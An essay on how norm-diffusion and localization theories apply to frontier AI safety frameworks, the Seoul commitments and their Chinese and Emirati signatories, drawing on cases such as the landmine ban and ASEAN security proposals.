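# Norm diffusion and localization theory applied to Chinese and Gulf AI safety commitments

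## Capability-threshold frameworks and who has adopted them

Norm diffusion is the spread of a standard of conduct from the states or organizations that first held it to others. Localization theory, a branch of diffusion research, studies how local actors change a foreign standard when they adopt it. Scholars of international relations developed both ideas by studying subjects such as human rights and regional security. A possible new case has emerged in artificial intelligence since 2023, when a few US developers began to announce in advance which dangerous model abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. Companies in China and the United Arab Emirates have since signed a pledge to do the same.

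A norm, in this literature, is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Companies that present themselves as developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, are expected to plan for biological weapons risks, but nobody expects this of a start-up with a customer-service chatbot. Unlike a habit, a norm obliges anyone who departs from it to give the others a reason. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Amazon's head of public policy describing the May 2024 pledge as the result of "a multi-year effort to establish global norms", though this does not settle whether the standard binds anyone in Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

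### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A frontier safety framework is the developer's published policy linking such thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. The names of these policies vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), and the thresholds do not always trigger the same response. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a threshold only as the point at which a model warrants a closer look and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

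OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how such a framework works. OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to severe harm in that field, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. OpenAI then uses the threat model to set a threshold called High. A model reaches High if it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

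That comparison with a baseline makes the threshold testable, at least in principle. Anthropic's counterpart compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. These hypothetical attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. According to the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices, as well as tasks in acquiring pathogens and a public biology benchmark.

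OpenAI reported that its research agent, deep research, was before mitigation "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", which is still below the threshold. Once a model crosses that threshold, OpenAI's current framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls while the model is still in development. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. These models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Under the blunter rule in the first version of the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigation, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or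 lower.

Much of this process depends on the developer's own judgement. OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful help and when a risk is small enough, and METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check whether a company has a threshold far more easily than whether the company applied it honestly.

### Origins and common elements

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept of capability-threshold frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. In October the UK government published a list of emerging safety processes for frontier developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each, and prepares to pause if the mitigations are not in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical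 Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says the frameworks emerged in late 2023 and identifies Anthropic's policy, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a primer by METR as the founding documents.

METR has stayed involved by drafting example frameworks, offering to help developers write their own, and keeping a public index of published frameworks. Anthropic's policy, which others might use as a model, has meanwhile changed repeatedly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, including the rewrite of February 2026.

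By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, the same number as in March. METR compared the twelve and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the parameters that make up a trained model | 11 |
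| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour that prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often tests take place, for example during training and before and after deployment | 9 |
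| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy will change | 12 |

Most of the elements that every company includes are easy to commit to, such as a promise to update the policy. A condition for halting development could stop a company from finishing its next model, and a third of the policies have none. By METR's count, three of the twelve policies (those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) contain no capability thresholds, so they are frontier safety frameworks only in a loose sense. Six contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

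This kind of count shows whether a passage is present, but the passage may be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the twelve policies, found commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. An adopter abroad can therefore match the US policies closely and still commit to rather little.

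### The Seoul Commitments

The practice became an international pledge on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI-governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs.

Signatories set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (paragraph II). They explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models come. A company may define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting, so long as somebody can assess whether the model has breached them.

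Under Paragraph IV, signatories describe the process they will follow if a model's risk reaches the threshold. They continue to develop and deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in early 2025, a deadline set in the preamble. Paragraph VII adds public transparency about how each company carries out the commitments.

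The pledge is voluntary, and companies have ways around it. It applies only to frontier models, so a developer that trails the leaders can argue that none of its models are covered. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI made an argument similar to the first in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Zhipu said that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. This plan is separate from the framework that Zhipu promised in Seoul, but Zhipu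 could easily apply the same reasoning to the framework.

Under the text, companies should also define thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with the international agreements those governments have joined. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but the law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among them. This left Zhipu, the Chinese signatory, in the odd position of having signed a pledge about thresholds when its government had not joined the parallel statement by states.

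### The Chinese and Gulf signatories

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates: G42, a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute that releases open models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further additions on 7 February 2025. METR counts four later signatories, two of which, 01.AI and MiniMax, are Chinese. This brings the total to three signatories from China and two from the Gulf.

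| Signatory | Country | Joined | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None by 3 June 2026 |
| 01.AI | China | After May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | After May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | Yes, by March 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |

The December dates come from METR's index of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The later date for Zhipu comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are missing from the table because they never signed, and neither has published a framework. Several Chinese companies have made a separate domestic pledge.

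G42 is thus the only one of the five known to have published a framework. Of the three original Chinese and Gulf signatories, it was also the only one to mention safety frameworks in its May 2024 statement, though press quotations may not mean much. Zhipu's chief executive spoke about aligning AI with human values, and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute spoke about trust and open source.

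### Signing, publishing, testing and acting

A developer can sign a pledge, publish a framework, test a model, or act on the result, and may do some of these without the others. The table is therefore not a ranking of how seriously each company takes the danger.

Signing the Seoul commitments seems to change little by itself. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts gave Z.ai, which had signed, a D- for safety frameworks, and gave Alibaba, which had not, the same grade. DeepSeek, another non-signatory, received an F, as did Mistral, a French company that signed in May 2024 but had still published no framework two years later. The panel attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, which requires, for instance, that providers remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities.

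Publication does not guarantee action either. xAI has published a framework with quantitative thresholds, yet the same index found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision. By then, four other US developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework, so their motives for publishing are harder to infer than in 2023, when companies had no such duty.

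A model can be tested without any commitment from its developer. METR has evaluated several models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and labels those evaluations "no company involvement", whereas it labels its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models "partnership". CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also independently examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Testers need not be signatories either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is not on the Seoul list, but its researchers Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assess frontier risks at length in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

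A company can act without a published framework, and a count of frameworks would miss such cases. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the open release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. Anyone can download and modify released weights, so a delay is a real restriction for a company that releases openly. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. This is one episode, known mainly from the company's own account, and a commercial motive for the delay is hard to rule out.

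### What needs explaining

Political system alone does not explain which developers have published frameworks. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute work under the same government, but only G42 is known to have published one. Mistral, which is based in a democracy and subject to the EU's AI rules, has the same publication record as Z.ai. Z.ai's chief executive signed the October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which no corporate leader at the other eight companies in the index had done, but Z.ai still has no published framework.

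A company's political setting may shape what it adopts and for whom. China's emerging system relies on legal obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing, with less room for a company's own published promises. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, the lack of a US-style document in China and the existence of one in Abu Dhabi are both weak evidence of how concerned companies there are about the risks.

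Three explanations could account for adoption under such different political systems. A developer or government may have accepted the standard as its own, copied its outward form to gain reputation or access to foreign partners and technology, or rebuilt it around existing domestic priorities. All three can produce nearly identical documents at publication. Adopters' behavior should differ later, when a threshold gets in the way of a valuable release or when the US companies that started the practice loosen their own promises. A developer that accepted the standard would keep to it, one that copied it for reward would drop it once the reward had gone, and one that rebuilt it would keep following its domestic priorities regardless of what the US companies did.

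## How norms emerge, spread and become internalized

Internalization means accepting a norm to the point that compliance no longer depends on reward or pressure, and few adopters start there. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described how a norm can reach that point through a life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalization. They built this model from earlier research, chiefly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, and argue that the actors, motives and methods change from stage to stage. Early adopters usually need to be persuaded, while later ones may adopt a norm only because others have.

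### The norm life cycle

A new norm starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or organizations that try to persuade others to adopt it. The Genevan banker Henry Dunant became one after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention and its rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders saw captured medics and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

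Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain the motives of norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself, because campaigning requires sacrifice. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from, and an organization with other purposes shapes the norms it promotes. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits. A norm usually has to be written into international rules before it spreads widely, since these rules define what counts as a violation.

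Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, it passes a tipping point and the cascade begins, in which adoption speeds up because other states have already adopted the norm.

| Stage | Who drives it | Motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working from an organization | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted, international organizations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise and censure, backed by sanctions and incentives |
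| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Hardly any conscious motive, as compliance is almost automatic | Professional training, repetition, habit |

Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, twenty states gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led rather than the most powerful states, and the United States and Britain lagged by ten to twenty years.

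Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, about a third of the world's total, and by December 124 did. Finnemore and Sikkink write that these 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty, but the treaty only opened for signature that December, and ratification came later. Even in this textbook example of a norm cascade, then, the figure counts states that had promised to join the treaty.

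From cases such as the landmine ban, Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. They concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Which states adopt also matters. A state is critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without it. France and Britain were critical to the ban because they produced landmines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. The decision by France and Britain to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Adoption doesn't have to be unanimous, since the ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

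At the end of the cascade, a norm is internalized and people stop arguing about it. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether armies may shoot medics. Researchers find internalized norms hard to detect because nobody bothers to defend them. Norms that are still spreading leave more evidence. When the United States explained why it had to keep mines in South Korea, the explanation showed that it recognized a norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore distinguish a norm's existence from compliance with it, and look for evidence that a norm exists in the reasons actors give.

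### How one reluctant actor can stop a cascade

A sociological model twenty years older than the life cycle shows one way tipping can work. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have made the same choice, such as joining a riot or a strike. Each person has a threshold, the proportion of the group that must join before he or she will. The term "adoption threshold" avoids confusion with the unrelated capability thresholds in safety frameworks.

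Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These adoption thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator riots alone, because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting first. Yet the two crowds are almost identical.

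The same arithmetic works for five imaginary AI developers deciding whether to publish a safety framework.

| Developer | Adopts once this many others have (group 1) | Adopts once this many others have (group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| Final number of adopters | 5 | 1 |

Granovetter writes the process as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose adoption threshold is x or lower. The process stops when another round changes nothing. In group 1, the number of adopters climbs from one to five. In group 2, only A has an adoption threshold of one or lower, so the number stays at one.

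Suppose a law now compels E, the most reluctant developer in group 2, to publish. With two frameworks published, B and C reach their adoption thresholds and publish, and then D does. All five have adopted, but only A would have done so unprompted. An observer who counted frameworks would see the same total as in group 1 and might conclude that the developers share a conviction that most of them lack. Granovetter warns against inferring individual attitudes from a collective outcome in this way, and that warning is the main reason to distrust a rising count of frameworks as evidence of internalization.

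The simple version of the model does not account for people who leave the riot, so it cannot describe AI developers that publish a framework and later weaken it.

### From insincere to sincere adoption

An actor that adopts a norm for appearances may still end up bound by what it said. The best-known account of how this happens is the spiral model of human rights change, which Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1999. *Introduction and overview*, by Risse and Ropp, restates the model's five phases.

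In the first phase, repression, governments abuse their citizens and keep outsiders from learning enough to object. The second phase, denial, begins once campaigners abroad have gathered evidence. Governments reject the criticism and dispute that foreigners have any right to make it, but by responding they enter the argument. In the third phase, they make tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners or signing a treaty, to get critics "off their backs". They expect these concessions to have few consequences. But domestic campaigners can now organize more openly and quote their governments' promises, and the governments must either concede more or return to repression.

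If the government yields, the norm gains prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws, sets up human rights institutions and refers to the norm routinely in official business. The last phase is rule-consistent behaviour, a lasting change in practice. Risse and Ropp call the start of this path commitment and the end compliance, and they accept quantitative findings that ratifying a treaty does not by itself produce compliance. Some scholars have claimed that abuses grew worse after ratification.

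The model therefore depends mainly on what happens after a concession, and on whether anyone inside the country can exploit it. For an AI company, safety staff, auditors, customers or a regulator could play that role. Without them, the gap between policy and practice may persist, a condition organization theorists call decoupling.

Frank Schimmelfennig's idea of rhetorical entrapment depends less on domestic politics. *The Community Trap* asks why the European Union opened its accession process to ten Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998 and began negotiations with five of them. The member states that opposed enlargement had more bargaining power than those that wanted it. But all of them had long described the EU as a community of liberal democracies, and supporters gradually shamed the opponents into acquiescing by repeatedly pointing out that excluding new democracies would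 contradict this. The opponents did not have to change their minds about the costs. They gave in because they could no longer object in public without damaging their own standing.

Shame of this kind works only among actors who value one another's approval. *Goffman Meets IR* treats states as performers who present themselves strategically but must then act consistently with the role, and it limits this argument to international communities with a common ethos and dense interaction. AI developers in Beijing, Abu Dhabi and San Francisco probably do not form such a community. Even so, Zhipu gave its critics an argument when it said it was withholding its plan for artificial general intelligence because its models were not yet capable enough. By giving this reason, it partly conceded that it should publish the plan once it had a more capable model. In August 2026 the company, now called Z.ai,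 claimed that its GLM-5.3 model rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. That falls well short of general intelligence, but each such claim makes the excuse harder to repeat.

Even an adopter that behaves consistently may not believe in the norm. Jeffrey Checkel, who studied how European institutions influence the officials who work in them, distinguishes two types of socialization. In type I, people learn the role the group expects of someone in their position and perform it without calculating each time, whether or not they agree. In type II, they accept the norm as the right thing to do. A safety team that tests models for bioweapons risks because every frontier laboratory does so is playing a role. If it would press for the tests even after the other laboratories had stopped, it has reached type II.

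Only type II clearly meets this section's opening definition of internalization, because a type I role lasts only as long as the group that expects it. The two types look the same while the group is stable, so the best time to tell them apart is when the group's own behaviour changes.

Either outcome can involve self-interest along the way. Finnemore and Sikkink object to treating norms and rational calculation as rival explanations, because norm entrepreneurs plan shrewdly to change what others want. Risse and Börzel (2012) write in *Human Rights* that persuasion by argument alone is extremely rare in international affairs and that argument usually works together with incentives. A company that gained chips or contracts by adopting a framework may still have come to believe in it, so evidence that it was rewarded does not settle its motive.

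### Criticisms of the diffusion models

Critics have long complained that norm researchers study the norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and they mention the temperance campaign, which failed although many of its organizers had also campaigned for suffrage, but their main cases are successes. This weakens the one-third rule in particular. Researchers who look mostly at norms that spread will find that most had been adopted by a third of states along the way, but will learn little about how many others reached a third and stalled.

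A second complaint is that these models treat norms as something Western democracies teach everyone else. Risse and Ropp report that critics found a "linear teleological" tendency and a hidden ideological agenda in the spiral model. Risse and Ropp also concede that the model assumed a core of democracies that obeyed the norms themselves, whereas the United States broke the norm against torture under George W. Bush. The model therefore needs to explain how other states respond when one of these democracies breaks a norm.

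States that are expected to adopt norms can also promote their own. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, describe China as an emerging norm entrepreneur that promotes its own rules for the internet through socialization and material incentives, with Chinese companies playing a growing part. They found its ambition to overturn existing arrangements modest, since it prefers to work through the United Nations and other established forums. They also treat a norm as a combination of a problem, a value, and the behaviour that answers the problem. An adopter can keep one component and change another. For example, a Chinese document might keep the practice of testing models at set thresholds but apply it to a different list of dangers, a difference that a yes-or-no count of adopters would not record.

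The hardest cases for the spiral model are powerful authoritarian states, which the 1999 book left out. *Resisting the power of human rights* (2013) calls China "a particularly hard case". As its wealth and influence grew, China became less vulnerable to foreign pressure, cared less about foreign disapproval, and rebuked its critics more confidently. After the jailed activist Liu Xiaobo won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, Beijing threatened diplomatic and economic consequences to keep diplomats away from the ceremony. It still professes commitment to human rights at the United Nations while disputing what the commitment implies, which suggests that a government can stay at the stage of tactical concessions indefinitely.

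In response, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013) revised the model and extended the research to great powers, corporations and guerrilla groups. Risse and Börzel summarize the revised theory as four mechanisms (coercion, incentives, persuasion and capacity-building) and the conditions under which each is likely to work. Two of these conditions are material vulnerability, which is exposure to economic or military pressure, and social vulnerability, which is how much an actor cares about its standing in a group. An actor with enough prestige can resist social pressure by offering a rival account of what is right, as some governments did in the 1990s by appealing to "Asian values".

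These conditions apply fairly well to companies. Shell could absorb a boycott more easily than a small firm could, but it had a brand to protect, and campaigns over its conduct in Nigeria cost it serious revenue. Similarly, an AI developer that depends on foreign chips, investors or customers should respond to outside expectations more than one that sells at home and trains on domestic hardware. Risse and Börzel also suggest that shaming works best on stable democracies and that incentives may work better on authoritarian governments. If so, rewards should usually accompany early adoption in China or the Gulf.

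Silence may also result from a lack of capacity. A government may fail to comply because it cannot enforce its own laws, and a developer that has signed a pledge may fail because it has nobody able to run the tests. None of the three accounts of adoption covers this case, which looks much like indifference from outside.

The revision makes the model more accurate but less bold. The 1999 version described a path that very different regimes seemed to follow, while the revised version describes a path that some actors follow if they are vulnerable enough. A critic could fairly object that vulnerability is easiest to recognize once an actor has given in. For the Chinese and Gulf cases, this means judging vulnerability from facts such as export dependence before looking at what a company did.

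### Has a cascade begun among AI developers?

Capability-threshold frameworks fit the emergence stage well. METR acts as a norm entrepreneur, and its index of published frameworks resembles the Red Cross's collection of information about violations after the Geneva Convention. The Seoul summit served as the platform for promoting the norm. It is harder to say whether a norm cascade followed.

| Date | Signatories of the Seoul Commitments | Published frameworks | Legal duty to have a framework |
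|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | None (no pledge yet) | 1 | None |
| August 2024 | 16 | 3 | EU AI Act adopted, duties for general-purpose models not yet in force |
| March 2025 | 16 to 20 | 12 | As before |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 | EU duties in force, California and New York laws signed |
| Mid-2026 | 20 | Checks on single companies only | California law in force |

The August 2024 figure is the number of policies in METR's first comparison. The mid-2026 number of signatories comes from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a survey of US and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

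The number of frameworks rose from three to twelve between August 2024 and March 2025, but this is weak evidence of a cascade because the signatories had promised to publish by the French summit in February 2025. A shared deadline would produce the same jump even if the signatories had no influence on one another. The total then stayed the same from March to December, which is stronger evidence against a cascade, since each new adopter should have increased the pressure on the rest. Eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing ten months after the deadline, and at least two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not done so by mid-2026.

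The summits that had served as a platform also shifted away from safety. CSIS notes that the series left "safety" out of its title in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, and that international meetings turned towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Governments therefore lost an annual occasion to praise the companies that had published and embarrass those that had not.

Applying the one-third rule requires a population, which is clear for states but less clear for firms, because a company can decide for itself whether it counts as a frontier developer. Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) have published frameworks, well over a third, but the signatories had already promised to publish. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the five US developers have published and the other four, three of them Chinese, have not. If the population is every company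 that trains large general-purpose models, the twelve adopters make up at least a third only if there are no more than 36 such companies. Counting only the nine frameworks that contain capability thresholds lowers that limit to 27. Among governments, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, roughly one in seven UN members.

Whether the norm has passed the tipping point can thus depend on which population is counted, but its distribution across countries is less ambiguous. Of the nine frameworks with capability thresholds, eight belong to US companies (counting London-based Google DeepMind with its parent), and the ninth belongs to G42, in the UAE. By this measure, the norm has spread to only one country outside the US, which is too few to call an international cascade.

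The landmine ban could spread without the United States because each country that gave up mines made some fields safer. An AI safety framework meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists protects much less if even one other developer releases the weights of an equally capable model. Every company able to build such a model is therefore a critical actor, including non-signatories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

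### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Since 2025, a developer that published a safety framework may have done so because the law required it. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the Seoul Commitments. All nine included four duties: writing a safety framework, assessing risks, mitigating them, and publishing the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

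California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has since approved a bill that adds compulsory third-party evaluation. Signatories to the EU code define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Companies that decline to sign the code are still bound by the AI Act's underlying duties.

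The legislators largely wrote existing practice into law. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Both the California and New York bills at one point required outside evaluation, but these requirements were removed before signature. CSIS concludes that the heavier proposals failed while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Finnemore and Sikkink call this process institutionalization, which makes violations easier to identify. The overlap with existing practice may also help explain why the largest developers tolerated these laws, since most of them had already published the central document.

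Publication dates are therefore better evidence of companies' motives than the number of companies with frameworks. All twelve companies in METR's count had published theirs by March 2025, before any of these duties took effect. Their decisions were legally voluntary, although the EU had already adopted its AI Act and some companies may have been preparing for it. A framework that a covered US developer publishes or renews now is weak evidence of conviction, because the company would need one anyway.

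The EU's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the heaviest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk. If Z.ai or MiniMax published a framework now, access to European customers would be one plausible reason. But G42's framework predates the EU duties, so legal compulsion cannot explain it.

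## Local adaptation and strategic imitation

Localization theory focuses on the people who receive a norm and what they do to it, whereas the norm life cycle focuses on those who promote it. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) defined localization as local actors' active reconstruction of foreign ideas to fit local beliefs and practices. Acharya objected that earlier researchers had treated diffusion as a kind of teaching that set good global norms against bad local ones. They had therefore paid little attention to recipients who neither adopt a foreign norm outright nor reject it.

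Acharya took the concept of localization from historians of Southeast Asia. Older accounts held that Indian conquerors or traders had carried Hindu ideas into the region. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers had sought out these ideas themselves because they were useful for ruling, though later historians thought he overstated this. The Hindu notion of a universal sovereign raised a king's standing, and rulers could adopt it without giving up the older belief that a leader had innate spiritual energy. Similarly, in Thai shrines, Buddhist deities stood alongside local spirits, which made Buddhism more local and gave the spirits a place in a world religion.

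### From resistance to amplification

Acharya divides the process into four phases, each with a condition that helps it along.

| Phase | What local actors do | Condition for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Prelocalization | Resist the norm, because they doubt it applies to them and fear for their own institutions | Part of the existing order remains strong, while another part looks discredited or inadequate |
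| Local initiative | Borrow the norm and show a local audience why it is valuable | Credible local proponents come forward, and nobody takes them for agents of outsiders |
| Adaptation | Reshape the foreign norm, and adjust some local practices to match it | The norm can attach to an existing one and add to local norms without replacing them |
| Amplification | Build new institutions and practices in which the local influence remains obvious | Local norms can gain wider recognition through their link with the foreign one |

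Local actors adapt new norms mainly through framing, grafting and pruning. Framing means choosing language that connects a new norm to something the audience already values. Soviet supporters of non-provocative defence, for example, revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that they would not seem to be borrowing from the West. Grafting attaches the new norm to a similar older one, as when campaigners against chemical weapons invoked the existing norm against poison. Pruning removes the parts that do not fit. An AI developer could use all three on a frontier safety framework by presenting it as an extension of national product-safety law, adding its tests to an existing licensing procedure, and deleting the chapter on models that escape human control.

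Acharya notes that outsiders usually do the framing and grafting. Localization goes further because local actors change the norm's content. It is most likely when local leaders expect the norm to increase their authority without changing their identity, and when existing norms are too strong to replace entirely. It is also more likely if the group sees itself as unique and is used to remaking foreign ideas.

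Acharya uses the term displacement for cases where a foreign norm replaces a local practice outright. This may happen if people already regard the practice as harmful, and not merely inadequate. He cites Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's comparison of two campaigns. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded around the turn of the twentieth century because Chinese reformers were already trying to improve women's status. In Kenya, attempts to ban female circumcision in the 1930s failed because nationalists defended the practice as part of their culture.

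Displacement may also come later, because local actors may become less resistant to the rest of a norm as they grow familiar with its localized form. Acharya contrasts this slow change with tactical adaptation, which an actor may undertake partly under pressure and later reverse.

### Two proposals to ASEAN

Acharya compared the outcomes of two proposals with foreign origins that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) considered in the 1990s. One came from the idea of common security, which a commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out in 1982. The commission wanted rivals to seek security together through inclusive institutions, arms control and confidence-building measures, instead of relying on a balance of power. Common security also linked peace between states to politics within them. Between 1986 and 1990, the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each proposed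 an Asian institution similar to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE).

ASEAN's members at first resisted the CSCE model because it threatened their existing approach to security. They had avoided military cooperation so as not to provoke Vietnam and China. Their official policy of a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality (ZOPFAN) aimed to minimize the role of outside powers, and they preferred informal cooperation to binding obligations. Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas later said: "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia".

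The common security proposal recovered once local scholars took it up. Australia's foreign minister stopped citing the CSCE, and ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian think tanks, worked with Western scholars to turn common security into "cooperative security". The new version kept the inclusive approach and the rejection of deterrence but dropped the legalistic measures and the link to domestic politics. In 1991 the network published its own proposals, which made the idea seem local.

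The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Its confidence-building measures were voluntary, and it still had no secretariat when Acharya wrote. The pruning extended to vocabulary. A 1995 paper used "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" instead of "conflict resolution", which sounded too Western and intrusive.

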